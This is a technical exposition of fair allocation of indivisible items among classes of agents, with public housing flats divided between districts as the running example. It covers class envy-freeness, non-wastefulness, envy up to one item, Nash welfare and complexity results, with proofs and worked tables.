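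The city could also toss a coin, which gives the households equal chances but leaves the loser envious afterwards. *Fair assignment of indivisible objects under ordinal preferences* (2013) points out that when the planner may randomize, giving every agent the same chance of receiving each object trivially satisfies envy-freeness.

The remaining way to keep the flat in use without envy is for the household that gets it to compensate the other. Suppose the flat is worth 6 units of money to A and 5 to C, and A gets it and pays C an amount x. A then has 6 − x and would have x in C's place, so A has no envy if x is at most 3. C has x and would have 5 − x in A's place, so C has no envy if x is at least 2.5. Any payment from 2.5 to 3 therefore works. If C got the flat instead, no payment would work, because it would have to be at most 2.5 and at least 3. Payment removes the envy only when the flat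 goes to the household that values it more. *Fairness Towards Groups of Agents in the Allocation of Indivisible Items* lists some older notions of group envy that allow such transfers. Transfers are a poor fit for public housing, where many applicants could not afford to pay.

Most work on classes instead drops the last assumption and allows limited envy. How necessary this is depends on how often exact non-wastefulness and exact envy-freeness conflict, and on how much waste avoiding all envy would require.

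### When every agent likes every item

Suppose that utilities are binary and every agent likes every item, as might be the case with identical flats. Tastes then play no part, and the answer depends only on the number of items m and the class sizes n_1, …, n_k. Let n be the total number of agents. A matching that is both class envy-free and non-wasteful exists exactly when

m ≥ n, or m = min(n_1, t) + … + min(n_k, t) for some whole number t ≥ 0.

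The sum is the number of items needed to give each class t items, or one item per member if the class has fewer than t members.

If m ≥ n, the city can give every agent an item. Each class then has its highest possible value, so it envies no other class and would gain nothing from another item.

Now suppose that m < n, and let a_p be the number of members of class p who get an item. Some agent must go without, and that agent's class would gain from any item left over. A non-wasteful matching therefore uses all m items, so the numbers a_p add up to m. Class p could use at most n_p of the a_q items that class q holds, so it has no envy towards q if

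a_p ≥ min(n_p, a_q).

Let t be the largest of the numbers a_1, …, a_k. Comparing class p with the class that has t items gives a_p ≥ min(n_p, t). We also have a_p ≤ n_p, because each member gets at most one item, and a_p ≤ t, by the choice of t. Hence a_p = min(n_p, t) for every class p, and summing over the classes gives the condition.

Conversely, if m equals the sum for some t, the city can give each class min(n_p, t) items. No class has more than t items, so none envies another. Nothing is wasted, because every item goes to an agent whose class would lose 1 in value without it.

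For a total of four households, the condition gives the following results.

| Flats | Two classes of 2 | Classes of 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing to assign | nothing to assign |
| 1 | conflict | conflict |
| 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 3 | conflict | 1 and 2 |
| 4 or more | 2 and 2 | 1 and 3 |

The two columns differ when there are three flats. With two classes of two, one class gets two flats and the other gets only one, so the class with one envies the other. With classes of one and three, the single household has a flat and can't use a second, so it doesn't envy the larger class for having two. Unequal sizes can thus make both demands easier to meet, because a small class stops envying others once all its members have items.

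The first column also shows that an extra flat can create a conflict. With two flats, the city can meet both demands, but with three, it has to leave the third empty to keep the allocation envy-free.

If every class has at least m members, no class runs out of people to house, so the condition requires only that m be a multiple of k. *Fair assignment of indivisible objects under ordinal preferences* proves a similar result for agents who can each hold any number of objects and all rank them identically. These agents have an assignment that is envy-free for every set of utilities consistent with that ranking exactly when the number of objects at each level of the ranking is a multiple of the number of agents.

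These results depend on comparing classes without regard to size. *On the Notion of Envy Among Groups of Agents in House Allocation* (Gross–Humbert, Benabbou and colleagues, 2023) instead compares the smaller group with every equally large subgroup of the larger one. Its example has a group of six agents, a group of three, and four items that everybody likes. Class envy-freeness allows each group to get two items, but under the paper's definition, every division that hands out all four items causes envy. If the smaller group gets anything, at least three members of the larger group have nothing, and those three envy the smaller group. If the smaller group gets nothing, it envies the larger one.

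### How many items must stay unused

The proof also shows how many identical flats the city has to leave empty. It derives a_p = min(n_p, t) from envy-freeness without using non-wastefulness, so every class envy-free matching has this form. If there are fewer flats than agents, the city can fill the most flats by choosing the largest t for which the sum of the a_p is at most m and leaving the rest empty.

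Raising t by one gives one more item to each class with more than t members, which takes at most k items. If k or more items were left over, the planner could have chosen a larger t, so at most k − 1 items need to be discarded.

With few classes this is a small loss, but with many it can be the whole stock. Take 100 households and 99 identical flats, and divide the households in different ways:

| Classes | Flats per class | Flats in use | Flats left empty |
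|---|---|---|---|
| 1 class of 100 | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| 2 classes of 50 | 49 | 98 | 1 |
| 10 classes of 10 | 9 | 90 | 9 |
| 50 classes of 2 | 1 | 50 | 49 |
| 100 classes of 1 | 0 | 0 | 99 |

In the last row, the city must leave all 99 flats empty because it has no hundredth flat. If it housed anyone, the households left without a flat would envy them.

The bound of k − 1 relies on all the flats being equally good. Suppose two districts have ten households each, and there are ten flats that every household values at 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512. Both districts value any set of flats at its sum, so to avoid envy in either direction, they must receive sets with equal sums. Different sets of these values always have different sums, because each number has only one binary representation. Since the districts can't share a flat, the only class envy-free matching leaves all ten flats empty, which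 wastes a total value of 1,023.

It could instead give one district the flat worth 512 and the other the remaining nine, worth 511 in total. The district with nine flats would envy the other by 1. A rule that leaves all ten flats empty to avoid this envy seems hard to defend, even for someone who cares a great deal about equality between districts.

### When each class has one agent

An agent's *favourites* are the items she values most out of all the items, including ties. If each class has a single agent and utilities are non-negative, a matching is both class envy-free and non-wasteful exactly when every agent who values anything has one of her favourites.

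An allocation can be both envy-free and non-wasteful only if no agent values another item more than what she has. Suppose some agent does value an item j more. If another agent holds j, the first agent envies the second. If nobody holds j, it is wasted, because giving it to the first agent would raise the value of her class.

The condition is also sufficient. An agent who holds a favourite item cannot prefer anyone else's, and no further item can raise the value of her class. An agent who values nothing envies no one and has no use for any item. So no class envies another, and no item is wasted, because none has positive marginal value for a class that does not hold it.

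Both demands can therefore be met only if each agent who values anything can have a favourite item of her own. This is possible exactly when every group of such agents has at least as many different favourites among them as the group has members. This is *Hall's condition*. It is necessary because, for example, three agents cannot each have a favourite if there are only two favourites among them.

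To prove that the condition is sufficient, suppose that a matching gives as many agents as possible one of their favourites but leaves out some agent z. From z, we can go to each of her favourites, then to the holders of those items, then to each holder's favourites, and so on. Every item reached must have a holder. If one were free, each agent on the route to it could take the next item, and z would get a favourite while everyone else matched kept one, so the original matching would not have been the largest possible. The agents reached are therefore z and one holder for each item reached. They outnumber these items, which include all their favourites, so this group violates Hall's condition.

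*Envy-Freeness in House Allocation Problems* (Gan, Suksompong and Voudouris, 2019) uses this search to find such groups quickly. When each class has one agent, a planner can therefore check whether non-wastefulness and envy-freeness are compatible, even with thousands of agents.

If the flats are identical, a matching can be both non-wasteful and envy-free once there are as many flats as households, but if the flats differ, no number of flats guarantees this. If two single-household classes rank a thousand flats in the same order, without ties, then whenever either household gets a flat, the household with the worse flat, or with none, envies the other. The only envy-free matching is again the empty one, which is wasteful.

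For larger classes, an allocation is still envy-free if each class gets the highest value it could obtain from the entire stock, but envy-freeness no longer requires this. If two classes of two households each get one of two identical flats, neither envies the other, even though each could use both flats. A single agent always envies another who holds an item it prefers, but a class can want one of another class's items without envy because it compares that class's entire set of items with its own.

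### Discarding popular houses

Gan and colleagues also look for envy-free assignments, but instead of non-wastefulness they require that every agent receive exactly one house. If there are as many houses as agents, every house goes to someone, so an envy-free assignment must again give everyone a favourite. If there are more houses than agents, the planner can leave some out, and leaving out the most popular ones can help avoid envy.

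In their smallest example, two agents choose among three houses. Both like house 1 best, but the first agent prefers house 2 to house 3, and the second prefers house 3 to house 2. The planner can give house 2 to the first agent and house 3 to the second, and neither envies the other. House 1 stays empty, although either agent would rather have it. This assignment solves the house allocation problem but fails the city's test for waste. It is also not Pareto optimal, since the first agent could move to house 1 without harming the second. No assignment of these three houses is both envy-free and non-wasteful.

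Gan and colleagues generalize this idea into an algorithm. It tries to match every agent to a favourite among the remaining houses. If this fails, it finds a group whose members outnumber their favourites, discards those favourites and tries again with the houses that are left. It stops when everyone has a favourite or when there are fewer houses than agents.

For example, let three households choose among four flats:

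| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household 1 | flat 1 | flats 3 and 4 equally | – | flat 2 |
| Household 2 | flat 1 | flat 4 | flat 2 | flat 3 |
| Household 3 | flat 2 | flat 1 | flats 3 and 4 equally | – |

Households 1 and 2 both want flat 1, so the algorithm discards it. Each household can then take its favourite of the remaining flats: household 1 takes flat 3, household 2 takes flat 4 and household 3 takes flat 2. But if household 1 preferred flat 4 to flat 3, it would compete with household 2 again. The algorithm would discard flat 4 as well, leaving two flats for three households, and no envy-free assignment would exist.

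The algorithm must choose a group that outnumbers its favourite flats and contains no smaller group that does too. In the example, all three households together also outnumber their two favourites, flats 1 and 2. Discarding both flats would leave too few for the households, even though a solution exists.

With such a minimal group, the discarded houses must stay empty in any assignment that gives everyone a house without envy. Suppose the planner assigned some of the group's favourites. Each member with a favourite among those houses would envy its occupant unless she had one of her own favourites. Minimality implies there are more such members than assigned favourites, so at least one of them would be envious.

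Some later work studies how to minimize the number of envious agents instead of requiring that there be none. *On the Complexity of Fair House Allocation* (2021) shows that this is NP-hard even with binary utilities. The problem is much easier when utilities are binary and there are as many houses as agents. Every house is then occupied, so an agent without a house she likes envies anyone who has a house she likes. The only way to reduce the number of envious agents is to give more agents a house they like, which also raises total utility. *The Cost and Complexity of Minimizing Envy in House Allocation* (2024) proves that in this case a single allocation can minimize both the number of envious agents and total envy while maximizing total utility.

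### Deciding whether both demands can be met

The planner can settle the question by adding up class sizes if the items are identical, or by looking for distinct favourites if each class has only one agent. For classes in general, the problem is *NP-complete*, which means that a proposed solution is easy to check but there is probably no method that finds one quickly in every case. The planner can check a matching by computing what each class would get from every other class's items, and then the marginal value of each item for each class.

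The difficulty appears even with two classes whose members all have the same tastes. Suppose the districts are large enough to use every flat, and all households value three flats at 3, 3 and 2. A non-wasteful matching must use all three flats, and a class envy-free matching must give both districts the same total value. The flats are worth 8 in total, but no set of them is worth 4, so no matching meets both conditions. If there are five flats worth 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, the city can give 3 + 3 to one district and 2 + 2 + 2 to the other. In general, to find out whether a suitable matching exists, the city has to decide whether a list of numbers can be split into two parts with equal sums. This is the partition problem, which is NP-complete.

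In *Fair and Efficient Allocations*, Bu and Tao (2026) use the partition problem in this way for two agents with additive valuations. Gross–Humbert and colleagues prove a similar result directly for matching, with two groups of equal size, identical utilities and all items assigned. Their definition of envy is the same as class envy when the groups are the same size.

With binary utilities, the hardness comes from many classes with different tastes. *Fair assignment of indivisible objects under ordinal preferences* shows that it is NP-complete to decide whether agents with additive binary valuations have an envy-free assignment that hands out every object. Bu and Tao extend this to assignments that are also Pareto optimal. They note that for these valuations, Pareto optimality is the same as non-wastefulness, which here means that no agent receives an item she values at 0. The result also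 applies to classes, because a class of identical members can replace each agent with an additive valuation.

Requiring Pareto optimality instead of non-wastefulness can make the problem harder still. For general additive valuations, just checking that an allocation has no Pareto improvement can take too long. Bu and Tao show that the problem of combining envy-freeness with Pareto optimality belongs to a complexity class that most researchers believe is harder than NP, even for a fixed number of agents. Two agents are an exception. If all the items are divided between them and neither envies the other, each has at least half of the total value by her own valuation. Each still has at least half after a Pareto improvement, so the improvement creates no envy.

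A planner who is willing to discard items still has to find out how many. Bredereck and colleagues study whether a planner can distribute any items without causing envy. For additive valuations, this is NP-hard to decide even if all agents value the items identically. They construct instances in which the planner must either distribute all the items evenly or distribute none, and finding out whether an even split exists requires solving a hard number problem. With binary valuations, it is easy to decide whether some agent can get an item she likes without causing envy, but finding the envy-free allocation with the highest total utility is still NP-hard. These results carry over to classes, so it can be hard to compute how much utility the planner loses by requiring exact envy-freeness.

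These results do not settle the case of a city with few districts and binary utilities. For additive binary valuations and a fixed number of agents, Bu and Tao give a fast algorithm. It goes through the items one by one and records every combination of values that the agents could have for their own and each other's bundles. With classes, the value an item adds depends on which other items the class holds, so the algorithm would need to record more than these values. Bu and Tao also prove that the problem is hard for two agents whose valuations may be any functions with marginal values of 0 or 1. This does not show that the problem is hard for two districts, because class valuations have diminishing returns, which these functions may lack.

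## Envy up to one item when agents either like an item or do not

Exact envy-freeness can require a city to leave 99 flats empty because it has no hundredth. The usual relaxation allows envy that depends on a single item. Suppose each class makes the best use of the items it holds. An allocation is *class envy-free up to one item* (CEF1) if, for any two classes p and q, either p does not envy q or q holds an item j such that

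v_p(M_p) ≥ v_p(M_q \ {j}).

Class p may thus disregard any one of q's items before comparing q's items with its own. Class q keeps the item, and another class may disregard a different one. *Fairness Towards Groups of Agents in the Allocation of Indivisible Items* calls this condition TEF1. It adapts a condition for individuals that Eric Budish formalized in 2011. Benabbou and colleagues note that the condition for individuals was already implicit in 2004 work by Lipton and others.

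CEF1 removes the conflict over a single flat, because the city can fill the flat and still satisfy the condition. If household A in North gets the flat, South envies North, but the envy disappears once that flat is disregarded.

When everyone likes every flat, the condition requires that any two districts receive numbers of flats that differ by at most one, unless the district with fewer flats has housed everybody. The city can always achieve this by giving each flat in turn to the district with the fewest flats among those that still have an unhoused household. With 99 flats and fifty districts of two households, 49 districts get two flats and one gets a single flat. Exact envy-freeness would leave 49 flats empty.

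With binary utilities, disregarding one item lowers a class's value for a bundle by at most 1. Under CEF1, the number of satisfied members in a class is therefore at most one below the number it could satisfy with another class's items. A division can meet this bound and still violate CEF1. Suppose North has two households and one flat, South has three flats, and everybody likes all of them. North houses one household and could house two with South's flats, a difference of only one. But it could still house two after disregarding any one of South's flats, so the division violates CEF1.

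Like the condition for individual households, CEF1 is always satisfied when each class has one member and holds at most one item. It is also satisfied when the city hands out nothing, so it does not prevent waste on its own. The main question is whether an allocation can always satisfy both CEF1 and non-wastefulness.

### Why handing out every item is not enough

Lipton and his co-authors give each item to a party that nobody currently envies. If a cycle of envy arises, each party in it takes the bundle it envies. The procedure guarantees envy-freeness up to one item and allocates every item, but it can waste items when the parties are classes.

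Suppose North has one household, which likes only flat 1, and South has two households, which both like flats 1 and 2. The procedure may give flat 1 to South. North then envies South, so the procedure must give flat 2 to North, where nobody wants it. Giving flat 2 to South would have housed its second household and still satisfied CEF1, because flat 1 is the only one of South's flats that North's household likes.

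The procedure goes wrong because it looks at envy and ignores whether the recipient can use the item. *Fairness Towards Groups of Agents in the Allocation of Indivisible Items* reverses the priority and proves that, with binary utilities, a non-wasteful CEF1 allocation always exists and that a planner can find one in polynomial time. Its algorithm works as follows:

1. Take an item that no class holds. If some class would gain from it, give it to any such class. Otherwise, put it aside for now.
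2. If a class now envies another by more than one item, move an item that the envious class would gain from out of the envied class's bundle and into its own. Repeat until no class envies another by more than one item.
3. After trying every item, go back to those put aside. Stop when no class would gain from any of them.

### Moving an item to an envious class

Throughout the algorithm, each class has a value equal to the number of items it holds:

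v_p(M_p) = |M_p|.

This is true at the start, when both sides are 0. A class receives an item only if the item raises its value, and with binary utilities the increase is exactly 1. When a class gives up an item, it loses the one matched pair containing that item, so its value falls by 1. Every item in a bundle is therefore matched to a member who likes it.

Two facts show that step 2 works. First, the envious class can always use some item the other class holds. If p envies q, then q's items could serve more of p's members than p's own items do now. So at least one member who would get an item from q's bundle has none now. She likes that item, and p can give it to her without changing what its other members have, which raises p's value by 1.

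The other fact is that, if p envies q by more than one item, q holds at least two items more than p. Take any item j in q's bundle. Since p still envies q without it,

|M_p| = v_p(M_p) < v_p(M_q \ {j}) ≤ |M_q| − 1.

These are whole numbers, so |M_q| ≥ |M_p| + 2.

A move could still cause new envy elsewhere, for example between q and some class that it did not envy before. To rule out an endless chain of repairs, the 2019 paper adds up the squares of the bundle sizes. If p has x items and q has y, a move changes this sum by

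(x + 1)² + (y − 1)² − x² − y² = 2(1 + x − y) ≤ −2,

because y is at least x + 2. The sum can't fall below zero, so the moves must end.

For example, suppose North and South have three households each, and every household likes all four available flats. The city tries to give every flat to North.

| Step | North's flats | South's flats | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat 1 to North | 1 | 0 | 1 |
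| Flat 2 to North | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| One flat moves to South | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Flat 3 to North | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Flat 4 to North | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| One flat moves to South | 2 | 2 | 8 |

If North has three flats and South has one, South can house one household. With North's flats it could house two, even ignoring one of them, so a flat must move from North to South. Each then has two flats, and the sum of the squares of their holdings falls from 10 to 8. If North has two flats and South has one, South still envies North, but ignoring one of North's flats removes the envy, so no flat moves.

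The same sum limits the number of moves in the whole run. After the algorithm hands out an item, some class always holds it, so the algorithm hands out each of the m items at most once. The t-th item goes to a class with at most t − 1 other items and raises the sum by at most t² − (t − 1)² = 2t − 1. These increases add up to at most m². Each move lowers the sum by at least 2, so there are at most m²/2 moves.

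The algorithm never needs to exchange whole bundles, because a class can envy only a class that holds more items, so envy cannot form a cycle. But it does need to take back items it has already assigned. A city can do this on paper before anyone moves in, but not if it must assign each flat permanently as soon as it becomes available.

### Checking the withheld items again

An item that no class can use may become useful after a move. Let North consist of A and B, and South of C and D, with three flats:

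| Flat | Households that like it |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C |
| 2 | C |
| 3 | A, B and D |

Suppose the algorithm gives flat 1 to South, where C takes it. Only C likes flat 2, and C now has a flat, so the algorithm sets flat 2 aside. It then gives flat 3 to South for D. South now has two flats and North has none. North could use either of them, so it envies South by more than one flat. If flat 1 moves to North, C is left without a home. Flat 2 could then house C, so stopping here would waste it.

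When the procedure returns to the withheld flats, South receives flat 2, all three flats are in use, and neither district envies the other. A further round takes place only if some class would gain from a withheld item, and each round hands out at least one such item, so there are at most m rounds. At the end, every item in a bundle is in use and no class would gain from any item outside the bundles, so the allocation is non-wasteful as well as CEF1.

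### Fairness without a loss in total value

The algorithm can still lose half the maximum total value, as in the earlier example with agents a1 and a2 in different classes. If it gives o1 to a1, nobody can use o2, and a2 gets nothing.

Benabbou and colleagues avoid this loss by starting instead from an allocation that has the highest possible total value and no idle items. They then move items to envious classes as before. Each move raises one class's value by 1 and lowers another's by 1, so the total stays at its maximum. The result satisfies CEF1 and is Pareto optimal. They also don't need to check withheld items again, because handing out one that had become useful would raise the total above the maximum.

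With binary utilities, the planner can therefore achieve CEF1 without reducing total value. For districts and flats, the starting allocation is a largest possible matching of households to flats they like, which standard algorithms find quickly. If the city accepts envy up to one item, fairness between districts need not leave more households without a suitable flat.

Benabbou and colleagues prove their theorem for *matroid rank valuations*, which have diminishing returns and in which each additional item adds either 0 or 1. These include the valuations of classes with binary utilities and others that do not come from matching alone. If a quota limits a group to at most c flats, the group's value for a set S becomes the smaller of v_p(S) and c. This is still a matroid rank valuation, so the theorem covers quotas such as those in Singapore's public housing. Another example is a student choosing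 courses, where a second course adds nothing if it clashes with the first.

These valuations need a different proof that an envious party can use one of the other's items, because the party may have no members to match. Suppose that p envies q but that no single item of q's would add to p's value. By diminishing returns, all of q's items together would add nothing either. Then

v_p(M_q) ≤ v_p(M_p ∪ M_q) = v_p(M_p),

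which contradicts p's envy. The argument uses only diminishing returns and the fact that extra items never hurt. Without diminishing returns the conclusion can fail, as an example with shoes from the same paper shows. One agent has a single red shoe and another has a pair of blue ones. If only a matching pair is worth anything, the first agent envies the second but gains nothing from taking one blue shoe.

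### Maximizing the product of the classes' values

A planner can maximize the product of the classes' values, known as the *Nash welfare*, instead of repairing envy step by step. For a given total, the product is larger when the values are more even. If two districts have six flats in use between them, a 3–3 division gives a product of 9, while 5–1 gives 5 and 6–0 gives 0. Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that, with binary utilities, maximizing the product gives an allocation that is non-wasteful and CEF1.

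The rule fails when at least one class must have value zero. If three districts compete for two flats, at least one district gets nothing, so the product is 0 whatever the city does, and even leaving both flats empty would maximize it. Benabbou and colleagues therefore first maximize the number of classes with a positive value and then maximize the product of the positive values.

Such an allocation is Pareto optimal, because any Pareto improvement would raise the product or the number of classes with a positive value. It is therefore non-wasteful.

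To prove CEF1, first withdraw any items that add nothing to their holder's value, so that each class's value again equals the number of its items. Suppose that class p, with value x, envies class q, with value y, by more than one item. Then y ≥ x + 2, and q holds an item that p can use. If x is positive, moving this item changes the product of the two values from xy to

(x + 1)(y − 1) = xy + (y − x − 1) ≥ xy + 1 > xy.

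The other classes' values stay the same, so the original product was not the maximum. If x is 0, the move gives p a value of 1 and leaves q with at least 1, so one more class has a positive value, which also contradicts the choice of allocation. Hajiaghayi and colleagues' published proof has ≥ where > is needed, so it shows only that the product does not fall, and it does not treat classes with value zero separately.

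The planner has to withdraw the idle items because they can cause envy. Suppose A and B form a class, A likes flats 1 and 4, and B likes only flat 2. Their class holds flat 1, and another class uses flat 2. Flat 4 would add no value to either class. If the other class holds it anyway, A and B could both live in that class's flats, so their class envies it more than before. Fair-division papers call a bundle without idle items *clean*. Some call it "non-wasteful", as *Fair Division with Binary Valuations* (2026) points out, although an empty allocation is clean and may waste every item.

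Maximizing the product can require moving items even when no class envies another. In an example from Hajiaghayi and colleagues, two classes have four members each and there are six items. All members of the first class like items 1 to 4. In the second class, one member likes item 1 and two others like items 5 and 6. Giving items 1 to 4 to the first class and items 5 and 6 to the second is non-wasteful and leaves no envy, because the second class could use only one of the first class's items. Moving item 1 to the second class makes the division 3–3 and raises the product from 8 to 9. The algorithms that move items only in response to envy would stop at 4–2.

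The 3–3 division also has the larger minimum value and the smaller sum of squares, 18 instead of 20. This agreement is no accident. Benabbou and colleagues prove that, for matroid rank valuations, three rules always select the same allocations:

- maximize the product, with the addition for zero values;
- make the lowest value as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on, which is called the *leximin* rule;
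- minimize the sum of squared values among all allocations with the highest total.

The key step is that if an allocation has the highest total value but violates the leximin rule, the planner can always move 1 unit of value from one class to another that is at least 2 worse off, without changing any other class's value. Sometimes this takes a chain of exchanges through other classes, each of which gives up one item and receives another. The change improves the allocation by all three standards.

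For classes with binary utilities, the planner can find such an allocation quickly by treating the problem as a flow through a network. Each unit of flow passes from a source to a class, then to one of its members, to an item that the member likes, and finally to a sink. Each member and each item can carry only one unit, so a flow in whole units corresponds to a matching, and the flow into a class equals that class's value. Benabbou and colleagues use an existing algorithm that finds a maximum flow and balances the flows into the classes by the leximin rule.

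According to Benabbou and colleagues, Babaioff, Ezra and Feige independently designed a product-maximizing rule for matroid rank valuations under which no party can gain by lying about its valuation. The parties here are whole classes, so the rule would keep a district from gaining by misstating what its households like, but the result does not cover a household that lies to its own district.

### Setting aside any item

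CEF1 lets the envious class disregard the item that matters most to it. A stricter condition requires the envy to disappear whichever item the class disregards. In an example from Benabbou and colleagues, one class holds item 1 and the other holds items 2, 3 and 4. The first class gets a value of 1 from its own item and could get 2 from items 2 and 3, but has no use for item 4. Its envy disappears if it disregards item 2 or 3, but not if it disregards item 4. The allocation has the highest possible total value and satisfies CEF1 but not the stricter condition.

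A matching that maximizes the product and has no idle items also passes this test. The proof of CEF1 needs only one item whose removal leaves p envious, which is enough to show that q has at least two more items than p. *Fair Division with Binary Valuations* reports the corresponding result for agents who count the goods they like. The algorithm that moves items can also meet the stricter condition if it continues until no class remains envious after any single item is removed.

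### What happens to the leftovers

If the highest possible total value is U, an allocation that reaches U without idle items uses exactly U of the m items and leaves m − U unallocated. No class would gain even if it received all the leftover items, so the city can keep them for next year's applicants.

A planner sometimes has to hand out every item. Benabbou and colleagues left open whether this is always possible while keeping both CEF1 and the highest total value, and a theorem by Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026), in *When One Good Is Not Enough*, implies that it is. They start with a leximin allocation that has no idle items and give each leftover item to a class that no other class envies at that point. If this makes another class envious, the envy disappears when that class disregards the new item. An unenvied class always exists, because the classes in a cycle of envy could all do better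 by exchanging bundles, which the leximin rule excludes. The total value stays at its maximum throughout.

### Where the argument fails for other utilities

All these proofs rely on counting items. An item is worth 1 to any class that can use it, so moving an item takes as much value from one class as it gives to the other, and no class values a bundle at more than the number of items in it.

Part of this fails even if the classes differ only in scale. Suppose North values three of four flats at 1 each and the last at 0, while South values all four at 3 each, and both districts have enough households to use them. Giving every flat to South maximizes total value but leaves North envious by more than one flat. The leximin rule gives North the three flats it likes and South the last one, so that both have a value of 3. South then envies North by more than one flat, because it would get 6 from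 North's flats even after one is removed.

Maximizing the product of the two districts' utilities still gives a CEF1 allocation in this case. The product is highest when each district has two flats and North likes both of its own, which gives 2 × 6 = 12, compared with 3 × 3 = 9 under the leximin rule. Multiplying all of South's utilities by the same number does not change which allocation is best, because it multiplies every product by that number. Benabbou and colleagues prove more generally that maximizing the product, without idle items, guarantees CEF1 if each further item adds either 0 or a fixed amount to a class's utility, where the fixed amount may differ between classes.

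When a class values different items at different positive amounts, it can envy another class by more than one item even if it holds more items. Suppose North has five households and holds three flats worth 1 each to it, while South holds two flats that would be worth 10 each to North. North values its own flats at 3 and would value South's at 10 even with one removed, so it envies South by more than one flat. North can still gain from one of South's flats, since that step of the argument needs only diminishing returns. But moving the flat changes the division from 3–2 to 4–1 and raises the sum of squares from 13 to 17, so the sum can no longer be used to prove that the moves must end.

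We also cannot infer from North's envy how much South would lose. Mackenzie and Suzuki note the same obstacle in their own proof, which compares one party's value for a bundle with the holder's value for it. If a move gives North 1 and takes 10 from South, it can lower both the total and the product, and then neither can be used to prove that a fair and non-wasteful allocation exists.

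## Envy up to one item when items differ in value

When items differ in value, a planner who allows waste can still always satisfy CEF1. The envy-cycle algorithm of Lipton and his co-authors, described earlier, works whenever an extra item never lowers a bundle's value, and class valuations meet this condition. The algorithm gives each item to a class that no other class envies and removes cycles of envy by exchanging bundles.

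Once no circle is left, there is a class that nobody envies. If every class were envied by another, we could move from any class to one that envies it, and keep going until we reached a class we had already visited, which would complete a circle. The exchanges must end because each one gives every class in the circle a bundle it values more and changes nothing for the others, so the same arrangement of bundles cannot occur twice.

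The result is CEF1 because no class envied the recipient before it received the new item, so any new envy towards it disappears when the envious class disregards that item. Exchanges preserve CEF1 because they leave the bundles intact and no class loses value.

The algorithm can give an item to a class that cannot use it and still satisfy CEF1. Suppose one class has a single agent, another has two, and all three agents like all three available items. The algorithm gives the first item to the smaller class and the second to the larger. Neither class now envies the other, so either may receive the third item. If the smaller class gets it, the item goes unused because that class's only agent already has one, while the second agent in the larger class has nothing. The larger class now envies the smaller, but only by one item, so the allocation satisfies CEF1.

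### How much the algorithm wastes

*Fairness Towards Groups of Agents in the Allocation of Indivisible Items* measures this waste in simulations with 100 agents in three classes. In one version the classes had 74, 13 and 13 members, roughly the proportions of Singapore's ethnic groups, and in the other they were about equal in size. Each agent's utilities were random numbers between 0 and 1, which were then rescaled. The figures are averages over 100 runs.

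| Classes | Items | Wasted by the envy-cycle algorithm | Wasted with the marginal-value rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74, 13 and 13 | 100 | 39% | none |
| 74, 13 and 13 | 50 | 13% | none |
| about equal | 100 | 0.005% | none |
| about equal | 50 | none | none |

A rough calculation accounts for the first two rows. If the algorithm divides 100 items about equally, each class gets about 33, but the two small classes can use only 13 each. That leaves about 40 items unused. With 50 items, each class gets about 17, so the two small classes together get about 8 more than they can use, or 16% of the total.

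The last column shows the effect of a small change to the algorithm. Among the classes that nobody envies, the planner chooses the one with the highest marginal value for the item. In the example with three items, this gives the third item to the larger class.

The rule eliminated waste in every simulated case, but it can leave waste in others. In a six-item example with binary utilities from the 2019 paper, it can give items 1 and 2 to one class and items 3, 4 and 5 to another. The first class then envies the second, so only the first may receive item 6. Item 6 is wasted because the only member of the first class who likes it already has item 1, while a member of the second class likes it and has nothing.

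Giving item 6 to the second class would not have solved the problem, because the first class would then have envied it by two items. The mistake came earlier, when the rule broke a tie in favour of the second class. If the first class gets items 1, 2 and 3 and the second gets the rest, the allocation is both CEF1 and non-wasteful.

Benabbou and colleagues describe a version of the rule that chooses both the class and the item, always taking the pair with the highest marginal value. This version can also waste items. In the earlier example, where North's only household likes only flat 1, flat 1 can still go to South in a tie, and North must then receive flat 2.

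### Why waste requires zero marginal values

An item can be wasted only if nobody holds it or its holder would lose nothing by giving it up. If every item has a positive marginal value for every class, whatever else the class holds, then any allocation that hands out all the items wastes none of them. The envy-cycle algorithm hands out all the items, so in that case its allocation is both CEF1 and non-wasteful.

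A city meets this condition if every district has at least as many households as there are flats, and every household places some value on every flat. Whenever a district receives another flat, at least one of its households still has none, and moving that household into the new flat raises the district's total value.

The condition fails for any class with fewer members than there are items. If such a class holds more items than it has members, its best matching leaves at least one item out, and the class loses no value if that item is removed. Marginal values can also be zero because some members have no use for certain items. Conflicts between CEF1 and non-wastefulness can therefore arise only from limited capacity or from items that some agents do not value.

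An allocation can avoid waste even when classes are small. If every agent values every item and no class holds more items than it has members, then every item is in use and its holder would lose by giving it up. In the simulations with equal classes, each class had about as many members as its share of the 100 items, which helps explain why there was almost no waste.

### Choosing the CEF1 allocation with the highest total value

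An allocation with the highest total value among all CEF1 allocations can still be wasteful. Proposition 1 of the 2019 paper shows this with the five-item example discussed earlier under non-wastefulness. Each of the two members of the smaller class values items 1 to 5 at 2, 2, 4, 4 and 1, and each of the three members of the larger class values them at 0, 0, 8, 8 and 1.

| Requirement | Smaller class | Larger class | Unassigned | Highest total |
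|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 and 2 | 3, 4 and 5 | – | 4 + 17 = 21 |
| CEF1 | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 | 5 | 4 + 16 = 20 |
| CEF1 and non-wasteful | 1 and 3 | 2, 4 and 5 | – | 6 + 9 = 15 |

To see why the last row can reach at most 15, suppose first that the larger class holds both items 3 and 4. The smaller class could use item 5 only by going without item 1 or 2, and that item would then be wasted. Avoiding waste therefore means giving item 5 to the larger class, which violates CEF1, as shown earlier.

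If the larger class holds only one of items 3 and 4, it gets at most 8 + 1 and the smaller class gets at most 4 + 2, so the total is at most 15. If the larger class holds neither, the total is at most 9.

The example rules out one way of proving that CEF1 and non-wastefulness are always compatible, which is to maximize total value subject to CEF1. It does not show that the two conflict, because the allocation in the last row is completely envy-free.

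Finding that maximum is also hard. The 2019 paper proves that deciding whether some CEF1 allocation reaches a given total value is NP-complete, even with three classes. The proof again uses the problem of splitting a list of numbers into two parts with equal sums.

The example has one item for each number in the list 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, which adds up to 12, and two precious items. Each of the first two classes has one member per numbered item, who values that item at its number and the other numbered items at zero. Each of these classes also has one extra member, who values either precious item at 6, half the sum of the list. The third class has two members, who each value a different precious item at some huge amount K.

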